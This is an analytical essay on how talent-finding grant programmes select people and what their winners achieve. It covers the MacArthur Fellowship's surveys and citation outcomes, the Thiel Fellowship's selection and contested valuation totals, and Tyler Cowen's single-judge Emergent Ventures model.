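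Counts of single classes give a rough idea of how many fellows have no institution. Bill Benzon sorted the 24 fellows of 2017 by employment on his blog, New Savanna (2017). Fourteen had university posts, twelve of them secure. Six worked for other organisations, including several they had founded, and four (17%) were self-employed. In the 2026 class, Pollard names a university for 12 of the 20. Seven of the other eight are artists, writers or musicians, and the eighth is Marika Holland, a climate scientist whose employer the article doesn't give. So at most 35–40% of the class had no institution, and probably fewer, since an artist may have a teaching job that a newspaper list leaves out.

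Unaffiliated researchers are much rarer than unaffiliated artists. Ten of the eleven scientists and scholars in the 2026 class were at universities, and Holland is the only possible exception. Benzon's four self-employed fellows were a painter, a singer, a theatre artist and Trevor Paglen, who is both an artist and a geographer. Conrad mentions two independent researchers who received the fellowship: Philip Kahl, a field biologist who studied African storks, in 1988, and Pamela Long, a historian of technology, in 2014. She argues that such people are harder to find now because most sciences need equipment that only large institutions own. That doesn't explain the shortage of independent historians, economists or mathematicians, who need little more than a library and a computer.

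Nominators may not be the reason that many MacArthur Fellows hold university posts. Scholars and artists apply for Guggenheim Fellowships themselves, and the Guggenheim Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Guggenheim Fellows* reports that more than a third of that class had no full-time college or university post. The comparable MacArthur shares are about 42% for 2017 and 40% for 2026. The comparison is loose because the two foundations fund different mixes of fields, but it gives no sign that nominators are worse than an open call at finding people outside universities.

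Critics have complained for decades about fellowships going to professors. The Root's *How to Be a Black Genius* describes critics in the 1990s who said the money went to mostly white, male and well-established academics who hardly needed it. Benzon wants the foundation to stop funding people with secure jobs. By his count, they made up between 50% and 63% of each class from 2013 to 2017, although the foundation says it looks for people "on the precipice" of a discovery. He has a good point about living costs, since tenured professors can already cover theirs.

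A professor may have a salary but no money for the work she most wants to do. Ángel Adames Corraliza, an atmospheric scientist and 2025 fellow, told PBS that he had expected to scale down his research because of government funding cuts. He thought the award might let him pursue theoretical ideas that are harder to fund. The fellowship can serve as a research grant for someone like him and as a salary for a self-employed painter.

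### Margie Profet

The programme chose Margie Profet in 1993, though critics accuse it of overlooking people like her. The MacArthur Foundation's *Margie Profet* describes her as an independent evolutionary biologist, aged 35 when she won. She had no PhD, and Boing Boing (2012) notes that her first degree was not in evolutionary biology. She studied bodily reactions that look like malfunctions and asked what purpose they might serve. She argued that allergies defend the body against certain natural toxins, and she looked for similar explanations of pregnancy sickness and menstruation.

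Profet did have a sponsor in Bruce Ames, a prominent biochemist at Berkeley. Weekly Scientist (2009), a blog, recounts that she asked him such good questions that he asked what she did for a living. She was a waitress who studied biology in her spare time. Ames hired her to do clerical work in his laboratory, and she became the main editor of his papers. Her own papers got past tough reviewers, and the one on menstruation dominated the September 1993 issue of the *Quarterly Review of Biology*. That year the foundation awarded her $225,000 over five years.

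Ames discovered Profet when she was a waitress, and by the time the foundation's nominators found her, she was a published author from a famous laboratory. He did for her roughly what Charles Lindbergh did for Robert Goddard, though nobody outside the foundation knows who nominated her. The selection committee still deserves credit for ignoring her lack of credentials, which would have ruled her out of most academic jobs. But a decade earlier, when she needed help more, she had less work to show, and a nominator would have had great difficulty finding her.

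Durso reports that Profet used the money to change fields. Under a grant for reproductive biology, she would have had to ask permission or return the money, so the lack of conditions clearly made a difference. It is harder to say whether science benefited, because her best-known papers came before the award and their theories remain disputed.

Margie Profet eventually lost touch with almost everyone. A later instalment of Weekly Scientist's *Margie Profet's Unfinished Symphony* (2009) reports that in 2005 her family rang the foundation to ask whether anyone knew where she was. The staff remembered her fondly but did not know. Boing Boing, summarising a magazine profile, reports that she had probably been seriously ill for years and that few people realised. Her family found her in 2012. The foundation never asked her for news, but her fellowship had ended by 1999, so even strict annual reports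 would have stopped years before she disappeared.

### What fellows told the foundation

The foundation carried out its first full review in 2012–13. A consulting firm surveyed 704 fellows, and 300 (43%) responded. Of those, 93% reported better financial stability, 88% reported more opportunity to express their creativity, and 85% felt more independent. About three-quarters said the fellowship had a positive effect on how much risk they took in their work.

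The financial result is close to automatic, because the foundation had paid these people several hundred thousand dollars. David Callahan, a writer on philanthropy, makes this point in *A Word About Those Genius Grants and "Lotto Philanthropy"*, summing up the survey as showing that a sudden windfall is fantastic. The figure for creativity is more informative, but more than half of the fellows didn't answer the survey. If 88% of 300 reported more opportunity to be creative, that is 264 people. The true share among all 704 could therefore be anywhere from 38%, if none of those who didn't answer had more opportunity, to 95%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, although satisfied fellows had more reason to reply.

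Even a complete survey would have depended on fellows' own guesses about what they would have done without the award. Some of those guesses are persuasive because the fellows already had specific plans. Conrad writes that fellows have described being about to sell the piano, or to leave academic research for a commercial laboratory, when the foundation called. A professor who thinks the award made him bolder has much less evidence of what he would have done otherwise.

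The foundation considered a comparison study but ruled it out, saying there was no suitable control group. Yet its own records name candidates who reached the selection committee and did not win. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023) suggests that funders compare winners with runners-up, or choose winners at random from a list of equally deserving people. Runners-up would be an imperfect control group for MacArthur fellows, partly because they stay under consideration and some of them win later. The committee may also have had good reasons for preferring the winners. Even so, runners-up would be far better than no control group, and only the foundation can make the comparison because the process is secret.

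The foundation shows little interest in measuring fellows' work. In 2013 Conrad wrote that it did not track their books, patents and awards, and doubted whether these were the right measures. She added that if every fellow hit a home run, she would worry that they were taking too few risks. Her view is sensible if returns are heavy-tailed, but the foundation would then need to know whether the big successes happened and whether the fellowship contributed to them.

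In the 2012–13 survey of fellows, 8% said the award had a negative effect on their personal activities or on leisure time with their families. Others wanted more help dealing with the sudden publicity.

According to Carruth, a second evaluation from 2022 to 2024 surveyed, interviewed or polled nearly 5,000 people, including almost half of the 955 living fellows. It again found large benefits, such as new projects and more confidence in taking risks. The MacArthur Foundation says in its summary that the effect varied among fellows, often because of their identity and experience, and that some had negative experiences. The foundation doesn't say how many did or describe what happened. Carruth mentions the stress of the announcement and the unexpected burdens of a very visible prize, and writes of a "duty to care" for fellows. The foundation now holds regular gatherings and offers small grants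 for public events, but decided the selection process needed no major change.

These harms come more from the fame than from the money. A fund that paid people without publicity would avoid most of the harms, but its grantees would also miss the opportunities that fame brings.

### Citations before and after the award

Nepomuceno and colleagues measured what happened to fellows' published work. They started with the 238 people who became fellows between 2004 and 2013, then excluded 89 in the arts and humanities, 29 with fewer than 100 career citations, and one with no profile in Scopus, the database they used. The remaining 119 fellows were on average 42 years old at the time of the award.

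The study compared each fellow's papers from before and after the award. The "before" papers came out in the year of the award or the two years preceding it, and the "after" papers in the second, third and fourth years following it. The study left out the first year after the award because papers from that year could reflect work done before or after the fellow won. It counted citations over equal periods so that newer papers weren't at a disadvantage. For a 2004 fellow, this meant citations up to 2015 for papers from 2002–04, and up to 2019 for papers from 2006–08.

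| Measure | Median change | Middle half of fellows | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | −2 | −252.5 to +212.5 | 0.857 |
| Number of papers | +1 | −2 to +9.5 | 0.001 |
| Citations per paper | −3.3 | −20.8 to +5.2 | 0.005 |

The typical fellow published slightly more papers, each paper attracted slightly fewer citations, and total citations barely changed. The p-value of 0.857 means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 86% of the time if there were no real change. Total citations fell for 63 of the 119 fellows (53%), about what chance would produce. Nobel laureates in the same study fared worse, with a median loss of 80.5 citations.

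Age seemed to matter. The median change in total citations was +41 for the 66 fellows under 42, −26 for the 47 aged 42 to 57, and −110 for the six who were older. This would support a preference for funding young people, but the researchers warn that the result for the youngest group may be due to chance. Another reason for caution is that their methods section divides the age groups at 35 and 55, while their results use 42 and 57.

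Regression to the mean could explain the drop in citations per paper. Nominators tend to notice people who have just done something remarkable, and the committee sometimes waits for new work before approving someone, so a fellow's best paper may predate the award. Nepomuceno and colleagues accept that this may affect some MacArthur fellows. It hardly affects Nobel laureates, who usually win decades after their discovery.

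Another possibility is that fellows moved to riskier or less popular topics, as the foundation hopes they will. Conrad cites research finding that novel papers tend to appear in less cited journals and that short-term citation counts understate their importance. So a fellow who used the freedom well could do worse on this measure for several years. The survey answers about risk fit this explanation, as does Profet's change of field, although her award came too early for the study to include her.

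The two explanations make different predictions. If regression to the mean is responsible, the fellows with the best "before" scores should have fallen furthest. If riskier work is responsible, fellows should have visibly changed subjects and published more papers that hardly anyone cites, along with a few more that became famous. Median changes cannot show which explanation is right, and they are a poor guide to heavy-tailed returns because one fellow's enormous success would not move the median. The researchers have published their data, so someone could test at least the first prediction.

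Regression to the mean seems the more likely explanation for much of the decline, whereas the move to riskier topics is still a guess. But neither explanation shows how the award affected output. Many of these scientists were at an age when laboratories grow and output rises, which would raise the "after" figures even without an award, while regression would lower them. The total change could therefore be close to zero whether the grant was useful, useless or mildly harmful.

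The study reasonably dropped the 29 fellows with under 100 citations, about a fifth of those outside the arts and humanities, because citation counts that low are too noisy to compare. But this group may well include many of the fellows who worked outside academia, where publishing papers is not part of the job. The cut-off also included citations received after the award. A fellow who used the money to start a research career could have passed 100 citations as a result, while the study would have dropped one who stayed below 100 after giving up research or writing software instead of papers.

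## The Thiel Fellowship: a contest for people aged 22 or under

Anyone aged 22 or under can apply for the Thiel Fellowship, but winners must leave or skip university. The scientists in the MacArthur citation study, by comparison, were 42 on average when they won. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, founded the fellowship. *Permission to Think For Yourself* (Martins, 2026) recounts that he and three colleagues thought of it on a flight to San Francisco, the day before he announced it on stage in September 2010. They called it the "anti-Rhodes scholarship". Thiel had considered starting a university, but decided that colleges were too heavily regulated for him to change much, according to *How a Billionaire's Fellowship Spread Skepticism About College's Value* (Young, 2023).

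### What fellows get and what they give up

According to the Thiel Fellowship's *FAQ*, applicants must be 22 or younger and have no degree. They can apply at any time of year, and they apply as individuals even if they have a co-founder. They don't need a registered company, but they must show "meaningful progress toward a concrete vision". Fellows can live anywhere, and the programme takes no shares in their companies.

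Fellows now receive $250,000 over two years. The fellowship also offers introductions to founders, investors and scientists. Members of the first class each received $100,000, paid as a stipend of $4,000 a month, according to Newsweek (2017), which interviewed 22 fellows. Applicants originally had to be under 20, and Thiel raised the limit to 22 in 2015.

The requirement to drop out makes fellows work full time and deters people who are only mildly interested. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, though, because many fellows could go back. Daniel Friedman, who left Yale for the first class, told Newsweek that he could return if things went horribly wrong, and that the real sacrifice was leaving his friends.

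The award stayed at $100,000 through 2024, then rose to $200,000 in 2025 (Thiel Foundation, 2025) and $250,000 in 2026 (Thiel Foundation, 2026). Classes shrank from 24 fellows in 2011 to 20 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 12 in 2026. The foundation therefore committed about $3 million to each of the last two classes, up from $2 million in 2024, and all of the extra money went into larger awards.

Thiel doesn't want a much larger programme. In Awesome Capital's *Peter Thiel's $100,000 Offer to Skip College Is More Popular Than Ever* (2024), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, he argues that a bigger class would include more people who weren't ready. The staff would then have to develop those people, and he admits the staff aren't good at that.

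### How the organisers choose

Danielle Strachman, who had founded a charter school, ran the early programme with Michael Gibson, a former philosophy student. In 2011 they brought 80 finalists to San Francisco to pitch to judges, many of whom were Thiel's friends from technology and venture capital. Martins describes the foundation's staff later sitting among 40 binders as thick as telephone books, one for each finalist. (The two accounts don't explain why one has 80 finalists and the other 40.)

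Strachman would read out a name, and everyone would close their eyes and put a thumb up or down before discussing the candidate. She had used the same exercise with fourth graders. It was an easy way to make each person form an opinion before hearing anyone else's, which helps keep a group from following its most confident member. It gave less protection against the influence of Thiel, who paid for the fellowship and, as Strachman has recalled, sometimes dismissed candidates on intuition.

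| Class | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 400 | 24 | 17 |
| 2014 | 550 | 20 | 28 |
| 2016 | 6,000 | up to 30 | at least 200 |

Strachman gave the 2011 count in her interview with Young. NationSwell's *Inside the $100,000 Deal to Skip College and Start a Company Instead* gives the second count, and fellowship officials gave Newsweek the third. About three-quarters of the 2016 applications came from students at top universities such as Harvard and Stanford.

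The 2016 ratio overstates how open the contest was. Newsweek found that the organisers had recruited most of the latest fellows through Thiel's networks in the San Francisco Bay Area, not from the applications. An applicant without those connections therefore had a chance well below one in 200, and the contest had partly become a nomination process.

The organisers had always sought out candidates. Strachman told Young that only four or five students came to a coffee-and-bagels event at the University of Waterloo, in Canada. One was Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a network that runs programs and payments on a shared public ledger. Gibson recruited at MIT so often that the university banned him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his memoir, *Paper Belt on Fire*.

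In his best-known screening question, Thiel asks applicants for an important truth that very few people agree with them on. In Sourcery's *How The Thiel Fellowship Created $750B+ In Value*, a podcast page, Strachman lists the traits she looked for, including courage, the ability to act without permission, and "alchemy", meaning great progress with few resources. She distrusted applicants who leaned on test scores or spoke endlessly in abstractions. Gibson's criteria include *polytropon*, Homer's word for the wily Odysseus. The organisers have never published scores for everyone they assessed, so nobody can calculate how well these criteria predict success, though they may describe successful fellows well.

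Thiel has admitted to one systematic mistake, which was choosing some applicants because they told a good story about being entrepreneurs. He says that telling such a story is "somewhat correlated with being a good entrepreneur, but not tightly". He now wants people who have already started something. This should reduce the number of poor choices but, like the MacArthur committee's habit of waiting, it favours people who need the grant less.

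The 2026 class is an extreme example. *Meet the 2026 Thiel Fellows* (2026), a profile by the data company Specter, reports that Samuel Carvalho's wholesale business in Brazil had raised $14.5 million, about 58 times the value of his fellowship. Another fellow's company had raised over $5 million. Harry O'Connor, who builds AI models for robots, had already won a grant from Emergent Ventures, which Thiel's foundation helped to start. If the fellowship changes much for people like these, it probably does so through its reputation and contacts.

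### From asteroids to software

About half the winning pitches in 2011 were for ambitious science and engineering. John Burnham wanted to extract minerals from passing asteroids, and Laura Deming wanted to end the diseases of old age. Eden Full Goh had invented a device that turns solar panels to follow the sun and wanted to take it to poor countries.

By 2017 Newsweek could find few such projects among new fellows. Thiel said he had originally wanted scientific breakthroughs, but science was harder to do independently than software, which needs only a person and a computer. Cecilia Conrad gave a similar reason for the shortage of independent scientists among MacArthur fellows. The Thiel Fellowship's organisers had also begun to ask whether an idea had a clear path to market. Judges who invest in start-ups for a living may also find it easier to recognise a promising company than a promising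 experiment.

Thiel now regrets some of the early science projects. "Asteroid mining is great for press releases," he told the Journal, adding that perhaps the programme should have pushed back. Bill Aulet, who ran a start-up programme at MIT, said in Newsweek that the fellowship was fine for creating the next Red Bull or dating app, but maybe not for curing cancer.

Fellows are doing some science again, usually inside a company. The 2025 class includes founders working on regrowing limbs and producing rare-earth metals. Claire Wang, who simulates the nervous system of a tiny worm, is the only fellow in the foundation's 2026 announcement listed without a company name. In that announcement, the foundation says the fellowship is for "extraordinary young entrepreneurs", whereas in 2025 it used the word "individuals".

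### Counting success in billions

The organisers have changed how they measure success. In 2014 Gibson told The College Fix, a student news site, that 80 fellows had produced more than $100 million of "activity", a total that combined investment, company sales, revenue and grants. This counts some money twice, because a start-up can raise a dollar from an investor and later report the sales that the dollar paid for. By 2017 the organisers were counting company value, which they put at $2.5 billion for 138 fellows.

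Two much larger totals appeared in 2025. Arshad (2025), in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, an article for Fortune, reported over 11 companies worth at least $1 billion each (unicorns), with a combined value of over $100 billion. Sourcery reported over $750 billion, up from $550 billion before someone noticed that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been a fellow in 2012. Sourcery then added Anthropic at $170 billion, its valuation in a funding round that was about to close.

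Sourcery gives no breakdown, but we can estimate one by subtraction. Arshad names Ethereum as a success, but her total is too small to include the market value of its currency, ether. Of the companies and projects Sourcery lists, only Ethereum is big enough to explain most of the remaining difference.

| Part of the $750 billion | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Ethereum (the original $550 billion, less Arshad's total) | $450 billion |
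| Anthropic | $170 billion |
| The companies in Arshad's total | $100 billion |
| Unexplained, perhaps rounding | $30 billion |

The market price of ether supports this. About 120 million ether existed in August 2025, and the price was above $4,000 for most of the month, so the supply was worth at least $480 billion. Ethereum and Anthropic therefore account for more than four-fifths of Sourcery's total. Arshad's smaller total of $100 billion is also concentrated. She values Figma, which makes design software, at $40 billion and Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, at $29 billion, so those two could make up about two-thirds of it.

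Crediting a company's full value to one fellow is also generous. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven hold nearly identical stakes. Splitting the credit equally among them would make Olah's share $24 billion, and less if the people they hired were counted too. Lucy Guo left Scale AI in 2016, nine years before it reached $29 billion. Ether belongs to everyone who holds it, and Buterin wrote the paper proposing Ethereum around the time of the bagel event, before he became a fellow.

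The totals also change for reasons unrelated to the fellowship. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Using that figure in Sourcery's sum, with nothing else changed, raises the total to about $2.3 trillion. Figma, by contrast, lost value. Forbes put the fortune of its co-founder Dylan Field, a Thiel fellow, at $6.6 billion in August 2025 and $1.1 billion the following June.

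The number of unicorns is a little steadier, but it varies by source. Young cites an analysis by the investor Aaron Brown that found 11 among 271 fellows in 2023, or 4%. Sourcery's "unicorn hit rate" of 13.79% corresponds to 40 out of 290. New companies explain part of the increase. Counting people instead of companies may explain more, because all three founders of the recruitment company Mercor were fellows, so it would count three times.

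Even an accurate company value would be an odd measure of a charitable programme. A company's value is the price investors put on its future profits, so Full Goh's solar charity adds nothing to the total, though her device was in use in 18 countries by 2017. The fellowship also introduces its fellows to investors. Paul Gu, who co-founded the lending company Upstart, found "a very meaningful portion" of his investors through the fellowship's networks. The introductions clearly helped Gu, but if those investors would otherwise have backed an equally good start-up, the world gained less than Upstart's value suggests. Thiel's own funds have invested in Upstart and other fellows' companies. Thiel told Newsweek that he keeps a "super-bright line" between the charity and his business, and that these investments are passive and very small.

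The grants could have been a good use of money even if nearly all of the fellows' success was a selection effect. Grants to the first 290 fellows came to about $29 million. If the money and contacts caused just 0.03% of Arshad's $100 billion in company value, that would cover the cost of the grants, leaving aside staff and events.

### Summers, Wadhwa and the organisers' replies

In 2013, Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, called the fellowship "the single most misdirected bit of philanthropy in this decade." He also called it "meretricious in its impact" and objected to the signals it gave, according to Popular Science's *Why Peter Thiel Pays Students To Drop Out Of School*. He told Newsweek that universities needed to change, but that using charitable money to tempt students to leave was very dangerous.

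Thiel replied that universities were the ones misleading people. He said that tuition had risen at twice the rate of inflation without the education getting better, and that Americans owed $1.3 trillion in student debt. Strachman made a more practical case, telling Young that she meets graduates with heavy debts who could have got the same jobs four years earlier.

Vivek Wadhwa, an entrepreneur and academic, doubted from the start that the fellowship could teach anything about the value of college. In September 2013 he declared the experiment a failure, saying that it had produced no notable successes and that the modest ones involved fellows who worked with experienced people. He also argued that "for the vast majority of college dropouts, the opportunities are sparse" (quoted in Ngo, 2025, *From $200,000 grants to $100B startups*). Gibson's reply in his memoir is essentially a list of the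 companies fellows went on to build.

That is a good answer to Wadhwa's verdict on the fellows, which came far too early, since Figma didn't release a product until 2016. But it doesn't address his point about ordinary dropouts. Newsweek reports that American adults without degrees earn $23,900 a year on average, less than half what graduates earn. Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to Gibson, points out that Thiel rejects nearly everyone who applies, so even he doesn't seem to think the average student should drop out to start a company.

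Astral Codex Ten also says fellows are a special case because employers assume that someone without a degree couldn't get one, and a fellow can prove otherwise. This makes the fellowship a credential. Thiel told Newsweek he wanted to avoid that, but Martins thinks it may have happened anyway.

Summers worried mainly about students who would never be fellows, and the fellows' success isn't evidence about them. The harm he feared hasn't shown up in enrolment. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) reports that Americans still go to college in large numbers, although their confidence in it has dipped. Nobody seems to have measured how many students left college because of the fellowship, or how they fared.

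### What happened to most fellows

Dividing $750 billion by 290 gives an average of $2.6 billion per fellow, but almost no fellow is close to that average. Even by Sourcery's count, 86% of fellows have not founded a company worth $1 billion.

The foundation hasn't published outcomes for every fellow. The best independent evidence about typical outcomes is Newsweek's account of the 43 people in the first two classes. By 2017, 25 of them (58%) had stayed out of college and were still working on their own companies or projects, and six had joined established technology companies. So the typical fellow from those classes was self-employed or running something small five or six years later.

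Newsweek doesn't say what the other 12 were doing, but it reports that 12 of all 138 fellows had returned to college. If these are the same 12, 28% of the first two classes had gone back. That would fit the Journal's 2024 finding that about a quarter of all fellows eventually returned to finish their degrees, and would mean the low figure in 2017 mostly reflected how recently the later fellows had left college. Thiel says those who returned "got way more out of it by going back" after starting a business, and that the other 75% didn't need a degree.

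Some fellows returned to university because the first year was miserable. They had a stipend, a check-in every three months and little else, and several became depressed. John Marbach could get a meeting with any chief executive but was too young for bars and had nobody to spend time with, so he went back to Wake Forest University. David Luan went back to Yale, which then helped to finance his company. Thiel called the neglect of community "our biggest mistake the first year", and the programme added regular dinners, a psychologist and help with housing.

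Some fellows' businesses also failed. Tom Currier's shared-housing company collapsed after two years and its tenants faced eviction. Andrew Hsu raised $1.5 million for educational games and then laid off most of his 20 employees. Even so, 21 of the 22 fellows who spoke to Newsweek said emphatically that the fellowship had been good for them, including some who had left early. None named business success as the main benefit. They said they had learned more from real work than they would have in college, though they couldn't know how much they would have learned there.

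### The fellows who chose research

Laura Deming entered MIT at 14 and was studying biology there before she became a fellow in 2011. She later started an immunotherapy company and the Longevity Fund, which invests in companies working on ageing. She has stayed with her original goal for 15 years, which is rare among the early fellows, but mostly by funding other people's research rather than doing her own. A count of billion-dollar startups doesn't measure this kind of work, and it will take decades to tell whether it has lengthened anyone's life.

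Olah is closer to an unaffiliated researcher. According to Jay (2026), *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a Chinese article about Olah's career, he had left the University of Toronto to support a friend who was on trial over amateur chemistry. He was still out of university when he won the fellowship in 2012. He used the time to write illustrated explanations of machine learning on his personal website. They became popular in the leading AI laboratories, and Jeff Dean of Google took him on as an intern.

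The fellowship seems to have made more difference to Olah than to most of the founders. He had no degree, and investors do not fund websites of free explanations, so without the fellowship he would probably have had to find a job or go back to university. Field had other options. According to Newsweek, he left Brown after his third year, which suggests that the fellowship got Figma started about a year sooner. Field described it as a way to accelerate a business he already wanted to build. The fellowship's admirers overlooked Olah for years because they counted companies and he did not have one.

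### The finalists who lost

No published study compares fellows with rejected finalists. Brown's analysis compares the fellowship with college programmes for entrepreneurs, which take far more people and choose them far less carefully. Newsweek raises the objection that most fellows might have done very well eventually without Thiel.

The Thiel Foundation, like the MacArthur Foundation, could compare its winners with its runners-up. If it chose 24 of 80 finalists in 2011, then 56 others pitched to the same judges but got no money. Some of them may have dropped out of college anyway, encouraged by getting so far, in which case the comparison would understate the fellowship's effect.

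Palmer Luckey's case shows how hard the question is to settle from anecdotes. He wanted to apply but missed the deadline, and went on to found Oculus, the virtual-reality company, and Anduril, which makes weapons. He did this without the fellowship, but Thiel still backed him by investing in Oculus, and Thiel's venture fund helped to create Anduril.

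## Emergent Ventures and ACX Grants: one person decides

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reads the applications to Emergent Ventures himself and has the final say, whereas several judges voted on each Thiel Fellowship finalist. He runs the programme from the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, which launched it with a $1 million grant from Peter Thiel's foundation (Mercatus Center, 2018). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has run a similar programme called ACX Grants since 2021. He also decides personally, but he relies more on expert advisers and has published reports on what his grantees did.

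### Cowen's case for a single judge

Cowen explained the design in *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures*, a 2018 post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. He argued that a proposal to a large foundation goes through several layers of staff before anyone can approve it, and each layer can reject it. Suppose four people must approve a proposal in turn, and each rejects 10% of safe proposals and 50% of strange ones. If they judge independently, about 66% of the safe proposals and 6% of the strange ones get through. A single judge with the same tastes would fund 90% of the safe proposals and 50% of the strange ones.

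Staff also rarely help their careers by sending a controversial proposal to the boss, so they drop some strange ideas before anyone formally vetoes them.

Processing costs discourage small grants. If a foundation spends $5,000 processing any request, that adds 1% to the cost of a $500,000 grant and 50% to the cost of a $10,000 one. Foundations therefore turn small requests down, or people never send them. Cowen's third complaint was that leaders grow fond of their staff and come to share their views. Leaders then avoid risks to the foundation's money and reputation because they don't want their colleagues to lose their jobs.

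Cowen's remedy was "only a single layer of no". One person makes the final decision, consults others if he likes and employs nobody. This keeps the cost of approving a small grant low, and there are no staff with jobs to protect. Cowen called this a pop-up foundation, which would give away a fixed sum and then close. He compared it to a Singaporean food stall, where the cook has low costs and can impose his own taste. He thought at least 2% of philanthropy should work this way.

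Vetoes also stop bad proposals. If each of four reviewers catches half of the hopeless ones, 6% get funded, compared with 50% when there is one reviewer. Cowen accepts that a single judge will make mistakes, but says foundations make them too. A single judge will probably make more bad grants, though, so the model works only if returns are heavy-tailed enough for one great find to make up for many failures. Keeping grants small helps by limiting the loss on each one.

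The pop-up part of the plan didn't last. Emergent Ventures is in its ninth year and still taking applications.

### From application to payment

In his launch post, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), Cowen limited proposals to 1,500 words and said he would not fund people who couldn't get to the point. Applicants also give some biographical details and a rough budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019). The original form asked for one mainstream view that the applicant absolutely agreed with. Cowen called this a trick question because contrarian views had become fashionable. It is nearly the reverse of the question Thiel likes to ask.

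In the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, Cowen explained that his assistant printed the applications and he kept them in piles at home. He makes the final decisions himself, and sometimes writes back to applicants with questions first. In a questionnaire on the American Economic Association's website, he says that he sends many proposals, but not all, to outside reviewers, and picks reviewers who know a technical area that he doesn't.

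He turned down some early applicants because their plans were ambitious but too vague to be feasible, others because their field already had plenty of money, and some because they hadn't followed the instructions. Rejected applicants can apply again, but they get no feedback because there are too many of them. When asked about the most common mistake in scholars' proposals, he suggested timidity.

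Cowen promised at the launch to process most applications "promptly" but didn't specify a number of days. He should be able to decide quickly because he doesn't need to hold a meeting or wait for a deadline, though an outside reviewer can cause delays.

The median grant in 2019 was between $10,000 and $25,000, and Cowen said people who made progress could expect more. There is still no standard amount, according to *Emergent Ventures India by Mercatus Center* in the directory Startup Grants India. One early recipient, Leonard Bogdonoff, got $10,000 for a database that used machine learning to catalogue graffiti. He told the Chronicle that the sum was "not a make-or-break amount" and that he valued access to Cowen's circle much more. A senior newspaper editor wrote a detailed application asking for career advice instead of money.

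Cowen normally requires grantees to send him a one- or two-page report after about a year. He reasons that anyone who can't show progress in a short report probably hasn't made any.

Cowen told the Chronicle that the formal overhead was "literally zero", so a donor's $1 million becomes $1 million of grants. This is possible because Cowen donates his time and Mercatus's general budget covers the printing. A donor who had to pay a judge of similar standing would have noticeable overheads, especially on grants this small.

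### More than a thousand winners

Cowen announces winners in batches on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The first 50 cohorts took more than seven years. *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* came out in December 2025 and *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* in September 2026, a rate of about one cohort a month.

The 59th cohort has 14 entries, including a conference in London on legal obstacles to growth, a biographer in Krakow and a 15-year-old in Izmir who works on lab-grown brain tissue. Three of the winners are 15 or 16. Nine entries list no university, although some of those people may well attend one.

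The unofficial website Emergent Atlas counts 1,082 grantees in *The full atlas*, up to the 53rd main cohort in early 2026. Six more cohorts of about 15 people each would bring the total to roughly 1,170 by September.

The amount of money is less certain. Emergent Ventures had raised more than $4.25 million by May 2019. Two years later, George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* reported $60 million for more than 200 projects. Most of that was probably for Fast Grants, the COVID-19 programme that Cowen ran from the Mercatus Center. The center says Fast Grants awarded over $50 million. If the 2019 median still held, 1,082 ordinary grants would have cost between $11 million and $27 million, and any very large ones would add to that.

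Cowen has expanded Emergent Ventures partly by appointing other judges. A branch for India began in 2020, with Shruti Rajagopalan, a Mercatus economist, choosing the winners. In *Emergent Ventures India, sixth cohort* (2024) she describes a grant for a pilot study of whether dogs can smell several kinds of cancer on people's breath. She also funded four students to compete at a linguistics olympiad in Bulgaria, where one of them, aged 17, won a silver medal. By August 2026 the branch had reached its 18th cohort (Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures India, 18th cohort*, 2026).

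On Marginal Revolution, Cowen credits Rasheed Griffith with leading the selection for a branch covering Africa and the African diaspora. *Grantee, Emergent Ventures* mentions dedicated support for Ukraine and a minimum age of 13. In 2022 Cowen added awards for AI researchers in emerging economies, according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*.

### Why blog readers make a better pool

At the launch, Cowen asked his readers to spread the word. He now avoids advertising so that he isn't overwhelmed. He says someone, usually a previous winner, recommends a project to him almost every day.

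*Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation*, an essay, argues that Cowen's blog does much of the selection before anyone applies. Its links are often obscure and its points half-stated, which puts off many people. Those who keep reading tend to think as Cowen does, and some of the young and ambitious ones apply. Harvard, by contrast, attracts about 40,000 applicants a year and relies on a large admissions office to sort them. At ten minutes per application, Cowen would need more than three years of full-time work to read that many.

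By May 2020 he had received only about 800 applications in all and had funded roughly 10% of them. Harvard, Princeton and Yale accepted between 5% and 7% of their applicants, according to the figures in the essay. A high acceptance rate looks like a low standard, but it needn't be one. Imagine a judge who funds 80% of the strong applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the weak ones, and who could read either of two pools:

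| | Open call | Blog readers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 800 |
| Strong applicants | 200 (2%) | 60 (7.5%) |
| Strong applicants funded | 160 | 48 |
| Weak applicants funded | 490 | 37 |
| Acceptance rate | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Share of winners who are strong | 25% | 56% |

The judge is equally good in both cases. The blog readers have a higher acceptance rate and better winners because they include fewer weak applicants who might be accepted by mistake. The judge also has less than a tenth as much to read.

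But the blog finds only 48 strong people, while the open call finds 160. People who have never heard of Cowen can't apply, and an English-language economics blog will reach few talented electricians in Peru. The blog also selects for people who share Cowen's tastes, which may go with ability in some fields but not in others. Recommendations from past winners probably narrow the pool further, since people tend to know others like themselves. The regional branches correct some of this.

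According to the essay, this arrangement could break down if the award became famous, because more people would apply just for the credential and Cowen would need an admissions office. This seems to have happened to some extent at the Thiel Fellowship, which receives a large number of applications from top universities.

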